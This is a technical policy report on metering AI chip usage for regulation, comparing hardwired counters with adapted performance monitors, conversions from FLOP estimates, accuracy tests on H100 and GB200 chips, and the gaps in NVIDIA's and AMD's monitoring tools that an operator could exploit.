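# Metering AI chip use: hardwired counters or adapted performance monitors

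## What a usage meter must do

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, especially the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running AI models. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. A usage meter is the entire system that counts such a chip's work for someone other than its operator, much as an electricity meter measures a household's consumption for the utility.

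AI chips already have a performance monitor, a configurable block of counters that engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. Someone who wants a usage meter can adapt that block or ask the chip's designers to add counters whose function is fixed in hardware. The choice depends on what the count is for and who would gain from falsifying it.

### Who wants the count

Regulators have the most immediate use for a usage meter. The EU AI Act ties a developer's duties to the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office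 within two weeks. Developers work out the figure themselves. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they may track their GPUs or calculate from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is within a 30% error margin. A developer could therefore estimate a run of 10^25 FLOP at 7 × 10^24 and stay within the margin.

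So these rules lack independent compute figures more than they lack precision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU law with the UK's voluntary arrangement and with Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order that required reports on large training runs until a new order revoked it in January 2025. All three relied on self-reported compute, and none had an independent technical way of checking it.

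Licensing could also use the count to enforce a usage allowance, an amount of work that the chip counts down as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or needs a new licence. Errors matter more here than in a report to a regulator, where they lead to a dispute over the paperwork, because a wrong count can shut down a paying customer or allow unlicensed work.

A usage meter could also help verify agreements between states. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a party that suspects its rivals of breaking the rules has a reason to race ahead, and that evidence of their compliance would remove some of that reason. This is the most demanding use, and the one the technology is furthest from meeting. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it looks technically plausible but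 lacks working prototypes, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms fully, with another 4 years before enough chips in the field had them.

No chipmaker has publicly announced an AI chip with a meter built for governance. Because trustworthy numbers are so scarce, Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tries to infer activity from timing and memory behaviour instead of the chip's own counters. This gives statistical signs that a GPU is busy, but not a total that could be counted against a licence.

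The Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, would not supply a meter either, because it concerns where chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as mechanisms it might lead to. In June, Huizenga, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, offered a version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Every mechanism in that draft, including those in the catch-all category, must help show that a chip has not been illegally diverted. The draft does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. The closest it comes to usage is a later assessment of ways to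 prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. An official might one day interpret that phrase to include metering, but the interpretation would be strained.

As of early December 2026 the bill is not law. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and by November the Senate's text included the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). Lawmakers have since circulated revised wording (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Congress was still considering the legislation on 3 December (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). According to a Reuters explainer in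 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Nvidia has said that it will make some cloud providers outside the United States use its tracking technology, which also concerns location.

### The path of one count

An execution unit is a circuit on the chip that carries out instructions. One kind, the tensor core, multiplies matrices. If a wire inside the chip carries a 1 whenever a tensor core is busy, each busy clock cycle is an event, meaning something a counter can count.

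The wire leads to a counter, which is a row of memory cells with an adder attached. On each clock tick, the adder adds 1 to the stored total if the wire carries a 1. In a performance monitor, wires from all over the chip share a limited number of counters, and an event selector, a setting in a small register, determines which wire feeds which counter. Changing the selector makes the counter add a different signal to the same total. If someone sets it to a unit that the workload never uses, the total stops rising even though the tensor cores are as busy as before.

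The driver, the host computer's software for controlling the chip, usually reads the total from the counter and passes it to whichever program requested it. The host's operator can replace the driver with one that returns any number. It is safer to keep the value inside the chip and give it to firmware, the software that runs on small processors there. The manufacturer normally signs firmware with a private cryptographic key, and a chip that enforces this loads only firmware with a valid signature, so the operator cannot simply edit it.

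The meter's final output is a signed record. A security block on the chip adds the chip's identity and the period covered to the total, then signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip generate the key pair itself, because a private key made elsewhere exists outside the chip, at least briefly. They would put the public key in a registry where a recipient can look it up. The record also needs a sequence number, so that an operator can't submit last month's low figure again. Finally, it needs an attestation, which is a signed statement by the chip about its identity, firmware and settings. Without one, the recipient doesn't know which event the selector was set to count when the chip produced the total.

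A signature protects a usage count only after the count reaches the signing block. O'Gara and colleagues note that if someone corrupts the input to any cryptographic module, the output is worthless even if the module processes it correctly. Most of the difficulty in building a usage meter therefore lies between the execution unit and the signing block.

A meter must also keep its total when the power goes off. Ordinary on-chip memory loses its contents without power, so an operator could erase the total by unplugging the chip. As a remedy, O'Gara and colleagues describe a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value through a shutdown. Flash memory holds a value without power, but it is too slow and wears out too quickly to save the count after every arithmetic operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, perhaps hourly, and using a capacitor that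 stores just enough energy to save it once more if the power fails.

One chip's record also covers only a small part of a large training run. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s (FLOP per second) would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the EU threshold. Ten thousand such chips reach it together in under twelve days, and each then records a total of 10^21 FLOP. An operator who leaves out the records of two thousand of them understates the run by a fifth without tampering with any counter. The recipient therefore needs a list of the chips as well as their totals, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how networks of chips could report jointly. Totals also don't distinguish one large training run from a year of small jobs.

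A usage meter that reports only a few totals per month reveals very little about a company's models or data, which companies do not want to show a regulator. O'Gara and colleagues note that it is unclear how much information a monitoring component would need to identify what kind of work a chip is doing. Access to the counters might be enough, or the component might need to read the chip's memory. Any additional access increases the risk of a leak and gives attackers more to target.

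### Secure meters, and two properties that are easy to confuse

O'Gara and colleagues call the on-chip part of such an arrangement a "secure meter". Like a performance monitor, it counts a chip's activity, but the user can control and reset a performance monitor, whereas a secure meter's values must be outside the user's control. Nobody should be able to reset them except under allowed circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence. They name five quantities useful for monitoring AI work that the meter should be able to count: the volume of memory transfers, the volume of data sent off the chip, arithmetic operations, total instructions, and tensor core usage. The meter should also work with the chip's other security components, so that a recipient can be sure that the numbers come from the right chip and that nobody has altered them on the way.

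The definition covers a counter's values and resets but not its event selector. Hardwired and protected are separate properties that people often confuse, and a counter can have either one without the other. A hardwired counter has a fixed event, meaning that the designers connected it to one wire and no setting can connect it to another. A protected counter is one that the chip's operator cannot write, pause or reset.

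| | Operator can write, pause or reset it | Operator cannot write, pause or reset it |
|---|---|---|
| **Event selectable** | The ordinary performance monitor. The operator can clear the total or point the counter at an idle unit. | The total never falls, but its meaning depends on who controls the selector. If that too is out of the operator's reach, this is a locked monitor. |
| **Event fixed in the circuit** | The counter always counts the right thing, but the operator can erase yesterday's total before anyone reads it. | The operator can change neither the meaning nor the total. The read-out and the chip itself remain open to attack. |

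A usage meter is useless against a dishonest operator if the driver can clear its count at every start, even if the counter is hardwired. It is just as useless if the operator can choose what it counts, even if nobody can lower the total. A locked monitor fixes the second problem by putting the existing monitor's settings, including the selector that determines what is counted, out of the operator's reach. However, someone else may still be able to change the selector.

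### Four criteria and four opponents

This report compares the designs on four criteria. Die area is the silicon a meter takes up, which the chipmaker could otherwise use for computing. Verification effort is the work of showing that the count is right and that the protection holds. It tends to grow with the number of components that can affect the count, including firmware. O'Gara and colleagues say that the simplicity of small cryptographic modules makes formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, more feasible, and the same reasoning favours a small meter. Flexibility is the ability to change what the meter counts after the chip has left the factory. A meter needs considerable flexibility to count a new way of doing arithmetic that its original event misses, but none to handle a rise in a legal threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the threshold is only a number compared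 with the total. Resistance to reconfiguration is how hard it is for an opponent to change, pause or reset the count.

The last two requirements conflict, because an attacker can try to update any selector that a regulator can update. Low cost also conflicts with security. Ansari judges that adapting the existing counters is the cheapest route, because the silicon is already there, but also the weakest against an adversary, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware interfaces can reach them. In the near term, Ansari would use them where cloud providers cooperate with a domestic regulator, and would keep purpose-built, enclosed designs for cases that need more assurance.

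How much resistance a meter needs depends on the opponent. An ordinary user, such as a cloud customer, runs programs on the chip without special privileges. This user cannot access the counters if the administrator has restricted them, but can arrange the work to run on units the meter does not count. A host administrator controls the host computer and its driver, and can replace the driver, clear an unprotected counter, withhold records, or put a layer of software between the chip and whoever queries it. In a definition, "operator" means at least the host administrator.

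Whoever holds the firmware signing key can write new firmware that the chip will accept as genuine, and can use it to reopen a locked monitor if the lock depends on firmware. The key holder is normally the manufacturer, but could also be a thief or a government that can give the manufacturer orders. A person with physical access can cut the power at a chosen moment, disturb the voltage to make the chip skip a check, or open the package and try to extract the key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the physical defences of today's trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which chips run sensitive code, do not aim to stop an untrusted owner who has unsupervised access to the hardware.

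These levels are not strictly ordered, since an attacker may steal a signing key without physical access to a chip, or have a chip but never get the key. Ansari instead classifies attackers as companies, non-state groups or nation-states. Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, because no hardware can be guaranteed to withstand every attack.

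The likely attacker depends on what the count is used for. A company that reports its training compute to a regulator has at most a host administrator's access, unless it owns the machines and is willing to open them, and it has a reputation to lose. A buyer whose chip runs on a usage allowance usually has physical access to the chip and gains directly from every uncounted operation. When the count is used between states, all four levels of attacker matter, and the signing key is a problem even if nobody steals it, because the manufacturer that holds it answers to one country's government. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to their governance mechanisms unless several international parties had approved it.

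## Choosing what to count

The EU thresholds are in FLOP, so a regulator would like a meter that counts FLOP. An H100 can perform more than half a million FLOP per clock cycle, far too many to count one by one, so designers have to count something coarser and infer the number of FLOP from it. They could count clock cycles, instructions, data moving to and from memory, data moving between chips, or the cycles in which the tensor cores are busy. The choice matters because an ordinary change, such as storing numbers in fewer bits, can halve one of these totals and leave another unchanged.

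### Clock cycles

The circuits on a chip work in step with a clock signal, which on an H100 ticks up to 1.98 billion times a second. Counting these ticks, or cycles, shows how long the chip has run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses this count in a licensing scheme that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence gives one named chip an allowance of cycles, 10^15 in Petrie's example.

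Petrie gives four reasons for counting cycles. Cycles are the closest proxy for how long someone has used the chip, and time is a simple basis for regulation. The scheme only has to switch chips on or off, so it needs no finer measure. Every AI chip can keep track of its cycles. A chip also probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. Petrie adds that this check only works if the operator loses something when the chip fails it, such as the rest of the allowance.

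A given number of clock cycles can take more or less time, because a chip slows its clock when it gets hot or draws too much power. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, observed an H100's clock speed vary between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz during one long matrix multiplication. Petrie's licence would last about eight and a half days at the average of 1,352 MHz, but less than six at the chip's maximum clock speed. This variation does little harm, since a slower chip also does less work per second.

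The bigger problem is that a cycle counts the same whether the chip is multiplying matrices or waiting for data. A licence for 10^15 cycles caps an H100 at about 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP in FP16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits, but the chip may do far less. In the production jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, the chips averaged about 25% of their peak rate. Multiplying running time by the peak rate would overstate the work of such a job about fourfold, so cycles are unsuitable for measuring a training run against a FLOP threshold. They look like the right choice for an export licence, because rearranging the workload can't get more computing time out of the same number of cycles.

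### Instructions and data traffic

A count of instructions is a poor measure of the amount of work, because the arithmetic in one instruction varies widely. On the V100, a GPU from 2017, one tensor-core instruction performs 8,192 FLOP, while an ordinary arithmetic instruction performs one operation for each of 32 parallel threads. On the next generation, the A100, the tensor-core instruction works on a tile half the size, so the same training run needs about twice as many of them. Instructions are more useful for showing what kind of work a chip does. In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest examining the programs that the host sends to the chip, provided that one trusts the chip to execute what it receives. This would also show an outsider much more of a developer's methods than a total does.

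The memory traffic needed for a given number of FLOP depends heavily on the calculation. Multiplying two square FP16 matrices with N rows takes about 2N^3 FLOP. If the two inputs and the output each cross the memory interface only once, the chip moves 6N^2 bytes, so it does N/3 FLOP per byte. That is about 1,400 FLOP per byte for matrices with 4,096 rows and about 5,500 for matrices with 16,384. Traffic also depends on the number format. According to NVIDIA's description of the H100, FP8, an 8-bit format, needs half as much storage as FP16, so a developer who switched from FP16 to FP8 could halve the traffic while doing the same number of multiplications.

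Counting memory traffic captures work that a count of tensor core operations misses. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second to and from memory, so it must do about 295 FLOP per byte moved to keep its tensor cores fully occupied in FP16. A program that does fewer leaves them partly idle, even though the chip as a whole is heavily used.

Traffic between chips doesn't measure how much arithmetic each one does, and it changes whenever developers split a model across machines differently. But it is the only candidate that shows which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne describe how, without that information, a developer could cheat even if its totals were accurate. The developer could claim that 80% of a data centre runs finished models and 20% trains new ones when the whole building is training one model, or it could present stages of one training run as several unrelated runs.

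Petrie and Aarne propose to solve this by attaching FLOP counts to the data that chips exchange. Each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its own, and sends the log along with its results. The receiving chip adds any new entries to its own log and, where both logs cover the same chip, keeps the higher figure. Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

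A developer could still save a half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have an auditor check outside data, or make the developer wait before using it. If each run had a limit of 10^26 FLOP and restarting took three months, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. These measures rely on an accurate FLOP count from each chip, so traffic between chips can supplement that count but not replace it.

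### From busy cycles to FLOP

Counting the cycles when tensor cores are busy is the best available way to estimate FLOP, because tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic in AI work. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the FLOP in one layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models. An operator could hide some of this work by running it on the H100's general-purpose cores, but they reach only 67 TFLOP/s (67 × 10^12 FLOP/s), compared with 989 for the tensor cores in FP16. The hidden work would therefore need about fifteen times as many chips to run at the same speed.

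To turn busy cycles into FLOP, one starts from the peak rate. An H100 has 132 processor blocks, and the tensor cores in each block can perform 4,096 FP16 operations per cycle. Their clock runs at up to 1,830 MHz, somewhat below the chip's main clock. Multiplying the three gives the peak:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10^9 = 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s

The work done over a period is then:

FLOP = peak rate × busy fraction × time

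This assumes that the clock stays at its maximum. If it doesn't, the busy fraction must be multiplied by the ratio of the actual clock to the maximum. Tensor cores that are busy in 54% of cycles at 1,352 MHz reach about 40% of the peak rate. Pedersen and colleagues need this correction because their counter gives a fraction. A meter that recorded the number of busy cycles could skip the correction and multiply that number by 132 × 4,096, or 540,672 FLOP per cycle.

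The peak rate depends on the number format because a tensor core can take in more numbers per cycle when each has fewer bits. The H100's data sheet (NVIDIA, 2023) lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP16, footnoted "With sparsity". Sparsity skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, and the listed rate includes the skipped work. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high, about 989 TFLOP/s, which agrees with the calculation above. The data sheet also lists 989 TFLOP/s for a different format, TF32, but that figure includes sparsity.

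| Number format on the H100 | Data-sheet rate, with sparsity (TFLOP/s) | Peak without sparsity (TFLOP/s) | FLOP per busy cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 989 | 494.5 | 270,336 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 1,979 | 989 | 540,672 |
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 1,081,344 |

A total of busy cycles therefore can't be converted to a definite number of FLOP unless the meter also records the format. The meter could keep a separate total for each format, but a format invented after the chip was made would have no total of its own.

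A meter could also count arithmetic operations directly by adding the appropriate number of FLOP for each tensor-core instruction. This gives the quantity in the law, but it counts an FP8 multiplication as one FLOP, the same as an FP16 multiplication that takes twice the tensor-core time. A strict count of floating-point operations would also leave out 8-bit integer multiplications, which the H100 performs as fast as FP8 ones.

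### Testing the estimate on real chips

Pedersen and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the chips, published the most thorough test of this method in May 2026. They wanted to find wasted capacity in their fleet, where only about a fifth of jobs reported how efficiently they used the hardware. They multiplied the tensor cores' busy fraction by the clock ratio and compared the result with the standard software measure, model FLOP utilisation. For that measure, the training program calculates from the model's design how many FLOP it should need, then divides by the number the chips could have done at peak.

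They began with matrix multiplications, where the correct count is known because multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK FLOP. For each of seven combinations of chip and number format, they ran 500 multiplications of random size for five minutes each. The chips were the H100 and the GB200, which uses the newer Blackwell GPUs. The table gives the average error in percentage points of utilisation.

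| Chip and format | Average error | Within 2 points | Average error after tile correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 64% | 0.06 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 44% | 0.50 |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 73% | 0.07 |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 86% | 1.04 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 65% | 1.03 |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 96% | 0.70 |
| GB200, NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1.21 | 87% | 1.15 |

Pedersen and colleagues summarise the uncorrected errors as 1 to 3 percentage points, which is a fair rough range but understates the error for TF32 on the H100. Most of the error comes from the way GPU software divides a matrix into rectangular tiles. If the matrix doesn't fill the last row of tiles, the software pads it with zeros and the chip computes the whole tile. With tiles 256 rows high, a matrix of 4,100 rows becomes one of 4,352, which adds 6% to the work. For matrices of at least 4,096 rows whose size was a multiple of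 128, padding added 2 to 3% on average and about 9% at worst. For matrices below 512 rows, it could add more than 50%.

The correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the theoretical FLOP to the FLOP that the chip actually executed, which Pedersen and colleagues measured by rerunning each multiplication under a profiler. A usage meter can't do this, since it would need the dimensions of every matrix and would have to rerun the customer's work, so the uncorrected errors are the relevant ones. A regulator may not consider all of this to be error, because the chip does perform the padded operations, and a rule would have to specify whether they count.

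Clock readings added little uncertainty. The software samples the clock only at single moments, but even with samples 30 seconds apart over 50 minutes, that uncertainty stayed below 0.22 percentage points.

Real training jobs were a harder test. Pedersen and colleagues compared the two measures on 608 jobs from a commercial H100 cluster, all run by one internal research group in August and September 2025 on between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. The averages were almost the same, 25.1% for software and 25.0% for counters, but the two measures differed by 6.2 percentage points on a typical job. Their correlation, which would be 1 if they rose and fell in perfect proportion, was only 0.53. The paper's abstract reports r = 0.78, but that excludes 82 jobs whose software had miscounted FLOP. Even among the remaining 526, the measures differed by more than 10 points on one job in six.

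Agreement was better on large jobs, the ones regulators care about. The average gap was below 5 points for every job size from 768 GPUs up. But these jobs ran at low utilisation, so a gap of a few points could still be up to 12% of the total.

Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the software. In one case, 288 GPUs were training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. The training software assumed that those parts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers instead of 512, so it overstated the FLOP roughly threefold and reported 54.27% utilisation where the counters gave 25.58%. In another case, the software treated every layer of a mixed design as the same standard type, and reported 24.51% where the counters gave 15.56%. In a third, the software for an image and video model left out calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, and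 reported 26% where the counters gave 34%. After the fix it reported 33%.

These mistakes support using hardware counts, because developers' reports to the Commission may rest on this kind of software, and a threefold overstatement is far outside the Commission's 30% margin. Pedersen and colleagues also claim that large gaps consistently came from the software and not from the counters, but their own example doesn't quite support this. After they corrected the mixture-of-experts job, the software figure fell to 18.45%. The counters' figure was then more than a third higher, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining gap.

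The paper also shows how a change in number format can distort a meter's estimate. On a training run with 6,144 GB200 GPUs, engineers at times switched from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats to 16-bit only. The chips performed about as many FLOP per second as before, but the counter estimate rose because the same arithmetic kept the tensor cores busy for longer. Pedersen and colleagues could confirm this because they knew how much work the chips had done in each format. A meter that applied one peak rate throughout would have overstated the work done.

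None of these tests involved an operator who wanted a false count. The people who ran the jobs had no reason to disguise them, and the figures came from monitoring software on machines that the cluster's operator controlled. The tests measured the estimate's accuracy when everyone is honest, but not when someone changes the counters, the driver or the workload to lower the total.

### A run near the threshold

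Suppose that a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s in FP16 and the chips average 40% of their peak rate. Together they perform:

20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At that rate they reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 14.6 days. Someone who took the data sheet's 1,979 TFLOP/s at face value would expect it to take half as long.

Now suppose the run continues until day 16 and reaches 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. A meter that misses a tenth of the work records 0.98 × 10^25, so the developer appears to be under the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the same meter would read 36%, an error of four percentage points. That is more than the average error in any of the matrix tests, but less than the average gap between software and counters across the 608 jobs. The uncorrected estimate in the matrix tests also tended to be too high.

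If the recipient knows that the meter can undercount by up to a tenth, they can look more closely at any total above 0.9 × 10^25. This doesn't help against an operator who can choose the size of the error. If the same run used FP8 and the operator declared it as FP16, a meter that counted only busy cycles would put it at about 0.55 × 10^25, even though nobody had tampered with a counter.

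## Examining the monitors already on the chip

The estimate near the EU threshold depended on a count of busy tensor-core cycles. On today's chips, that count comes from the performance monitor and passes through several layers of software before anyone sees it. Chipmakers document much of this process so that engineers can interpret their readings. An examiner can use the same documents to find where an operator could change the count.

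NVIDIA's main documents cover Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a tool that administrators run on servers to monitor their GPUs. AMD publishes a list of the counters on its MI200 and MI300 chips.

### From a busy circuit to a percentage

In NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the part of the DCGM manual that deals with hardware counters, one example monitors the tensor cores of an A100. The number reaches the screen in five steps:

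1. Each of the chip's 108 processor blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors or SMs, has a tensor pipe, the route that tensor-core instructions take. In every clock cycle a signal indicates whether the pipe is active.
2. The user asks DCGM for field 1004, tensor activity. DCGM works out which hardware counters it needs, and the driver sets the event selectors to match. The user deals only with the field number.
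3. The selected counters add up the cycles in which the pipes are active.
4. DCGM's background service, the host engine, collects the counts through the driver, once a second by default and at most ten times a second.
5. DCGM turns the counts into a fraction, the active cycles divided by the elapsed cycles, averaged over all the blocks.

At the A100's top speed of 1,410 MHz, its 108 blocks complete a total of 1.52 × 10^11 cycles in one second. If their tensor pipes are active in 7.6 × 10^10 of those cycles, DCGM reports 0.5.

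The division in step 5 suits an engineer who wants to know whether a chip is underused, but it removes the total that a usage meter needs. To recover it, the recipient has to know how fast the clock ran. In an example from NVIDIA, a test program loads the tensor cores with FP16 multiplications and measures about 253 TFLOP/s, while DCGM shows a tensor activity of about 0.93. The A100's peak FP16 rate is 312 TFLOP/s, so an activity of 0.93 would correspond to 290 TFLOP/s, 15% more than the program measured. The two figures would agree if the clock was running at about 87% of its maximum, but the example doesn't include the clock speed.

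The metrics' names and scales can also mislead. SM activity counts a block as active if it holds at least one warp (a group of 32 threads), even when every warp is waiting for data from memory, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the chip is computing. NVIDIA notes that memory activity reaches at most about 0.8 in practice, so a fully used memory system appears to be idle a fifth of the time.

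AMD's *MI300 and MI200 series performance counters and metrics* (2026) lists raw counts, grouped by the part of the chip they come from. Some counters count instructions, and others count clock cycles, either all of them or only those when a given part is busy. For matrix arithmetic, AMD has separate counters for operations on 8-bit integers, FP16, BF16, FP32 and FP64, each in units of 512, so an FP16 reading of one million means 512 million operations. These counts are more useful than a busy fraction for checking a FLOP threshold, because they don't depend on clock speed and the number format is already known. The group has no separate counter for FP8.

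Even so, an examiner has to read AMD's definitions closely. The matrix counters have FLOP as their unit, but their definition refers to fused multiply-add operations, each of which is two FLOP (a multiplication and an addition), so the total could be off by a factor of two. Running a matrix multiplication of known size would settle which reading is right. Many of the other counters increase once every four clock cycles, so treating their readings as single cycles gives a quarter of the true figure. One counter has the same name on both generations but includes a class of memory instructions on the MI200 that it leaves out on the MI300. AMD also warns that its preliminary validation of all these counters is still in progress.

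On AMD's chips, the meaning of a number can depend on the order in which software selects events. To measure the average delay of a memory access, software selects an event that counts accesses in flight, followed by an accumulator that adds up that count every cycle. It then divides the total by the number of instructions. AMD gives formulas for five different delays, all using the same accumulator, so no one can tell from the total alone which delay it belongs to.

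### Who may choose the events

On NVIDIA's chips, the host administrator and anyone the administrator lets in may choose what the performance counters measure. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the company closed the counters to ordinary users after a security notice of November 2018. The notice responded to research on side-channel attacks, in which one program learns about another from indirect signs such as its use of shared hardware. The restriction is meant to protect users of a chip from one another and does not limit the administrator.

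On Linux, the root user and users with a general administrative permission can use the counters. Since driver release 565, a narrower Linux permission for performance monitoring is also enough. Release 610 added three NVIDIA permissions: one for counters within the user's own programs, one for the entire device, and one for detailed hardware traces. The administrator can grant each to a single user, a group or everyone. These permissions can't be limited to particular GPUs, though users can only profile GPUs they already have access to.

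An examiner should check an older driver setting as well as the new permissions. The older setting still works, although NVIDIA plans to remove it, and when an administrator has set it to open, every user has full access regardless of the new permissions.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They state this in the introduction but don't test it in their experiments. NVIDIA's documentation supports a narrower claim, that the administrator decides who uses the counters and can interrupt their collection. That control is enough to rule out an unmodified monitor as a usage meter when the operator is dishonest.

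The vendors' software also determines which readings are available. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes*, one release enabled profiling metrics on RTX-brand cards such as the A6000. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* marks several activity readings for video and image engines as deprecated from a certain driver version. Those engines matter little for AI training, but a regulator relying on a similar metric would need the manufacturer to commit to not removing it in the next update.

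### Metrics that have to take turns

A performance monitor can watch far fewer events at once than it can select from. DCGM therefore sorts metrics into groups, and NVIDIA's manual shows the groups for the T4, a GPU from 2018:

| Group on the T4 | Metrics |
|---|---|
| A.1 | SM activity, SM occupancy, tensor activity, FP32 activity |
| A.2 | FP64 activity |
| A.3 | FP16 activity |
| B | Memory activity |
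| C | Traffic to and from the host |
| D | Activity of the graphics and compute engines as a whole |
| E | Traffic to and from other GPUs |

A chip can collect metrics from different lettered groups at the same time, and it can do the same for metrics within one numbered subgroup. It can't collect a metric from A.1 at the same time as one from A.2 or A.3. The groups differ from chip to chip. For example, the T4 can collect SM activity and tensor activity together, but the V100 can't.

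This affects a usage meter because the FP16, FP32 and FP64 activities in the table refer to the general-purpose cores, where an operator could hide matrix work. To watch for that on a T4, an examiner needs metrics from all three A subgroups, so can't monitor any of them continuously.

When a user requests metrics that can't be collected at the same time, DCGM automatically multiplexes them, sampling each group for part of the time and estimating the rest. NVIDIA notes that users may not notice this. That is convenient for engineers, but an auditor could mistake the estimates for complete measurements.

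Suppose a tensor core is busy for one second in every four, so its true utilisation is 25%. The monitor has one counter for four events and counts each event for one second in turn. To estimate the core's busy time over the four seconds, the software multiplies the count from the one second it measured by four. The resulting utilisation is 100% if that was the busy second and 0% if it was not. As long as the core's activity and the counter's rotation stay in step, every reading will have the same error, so an hour of readings is no more accurate than four seconds of them.

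If the software picks its seconds at random, each reading is still 0% or 100%, but the average settles near the truth. An hour contains 900 such readings, and the typical error of their average is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 900) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The two cycles can also nearly match. If the tensor core repeats its pattern every 4.01 seconds and the monitor repeats its cycle every 4 seconds, the watched second shifts gradually through the pattern and takes about 27 minutes to cover all of it. A report on only a few of those minutes could be far too high or far too low. Regular patterns like this are common in AI training, where chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results many thousands of times.

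NVIDIA describes DCGM's method as statistical sampling. An examiner needs to know whether the groups of metrics take their turns at random or at fixed intervals, because that determines whether the error shrinks over a long run of readings. Reading faster doesn't help, because when a user requests multiplexed metrics at a high frequency, DCGM returns zeroes while it works through the groups. Those zeroes look the same as readings from an idle unit.

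### Pausing, and the competition for counters

Developers use profilers, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute, to find out why a program is slow by measuring its parts separately. On many GPUs a profiler needs the same counters as DCGM. A counter can follow only one selector setting, so two programs cannot use it to count different events at the same time. When a profiler and DCGM conflict in this way, DCGM may return an error saying that the resource is in use.

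NVIDIA's recommended solution is to pause DCGM, run the profiler and then resume DCGM. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling* reference for programmers, the pause call stops DCGM's profiling activities and the resume call restarts them. While collection is paused, DCGM stores a "blank" value for each profiling metric. Calling pause a second time has no effect.

A pause applies to the entire host engine, not just to one GPU or the program that requested it. If an engineer pauses DCGM for ten minutes to tune a program on one GPU in an eight-GPU server, the readings for the other seven also go blank, and the log loses 80 GPU-minutes of readings.

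A blank reading means that nobody measured the chip, while a zero should mean that the chip did nothing. If a reporting program converts blanks to zeroes, anyone who adds up the readings will count unmeasured time as idle time. A recipient should ask for the blanks and treat each one as time that needs an explanation.

Cloud providers sometimes let customers interrupt the monitoring. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* (2025) explains that certain metrics need exclusive access to the profiling counters, so only one process can collect them. The page lists the T4 and A10 among the GPUs with this conflict and notes that most other models don't have it. A customer can pause collection for up to 600 seconds from inside the container running their software. Collection then resumes automatically, and the customer must wait 60 seconds before pausing it again.

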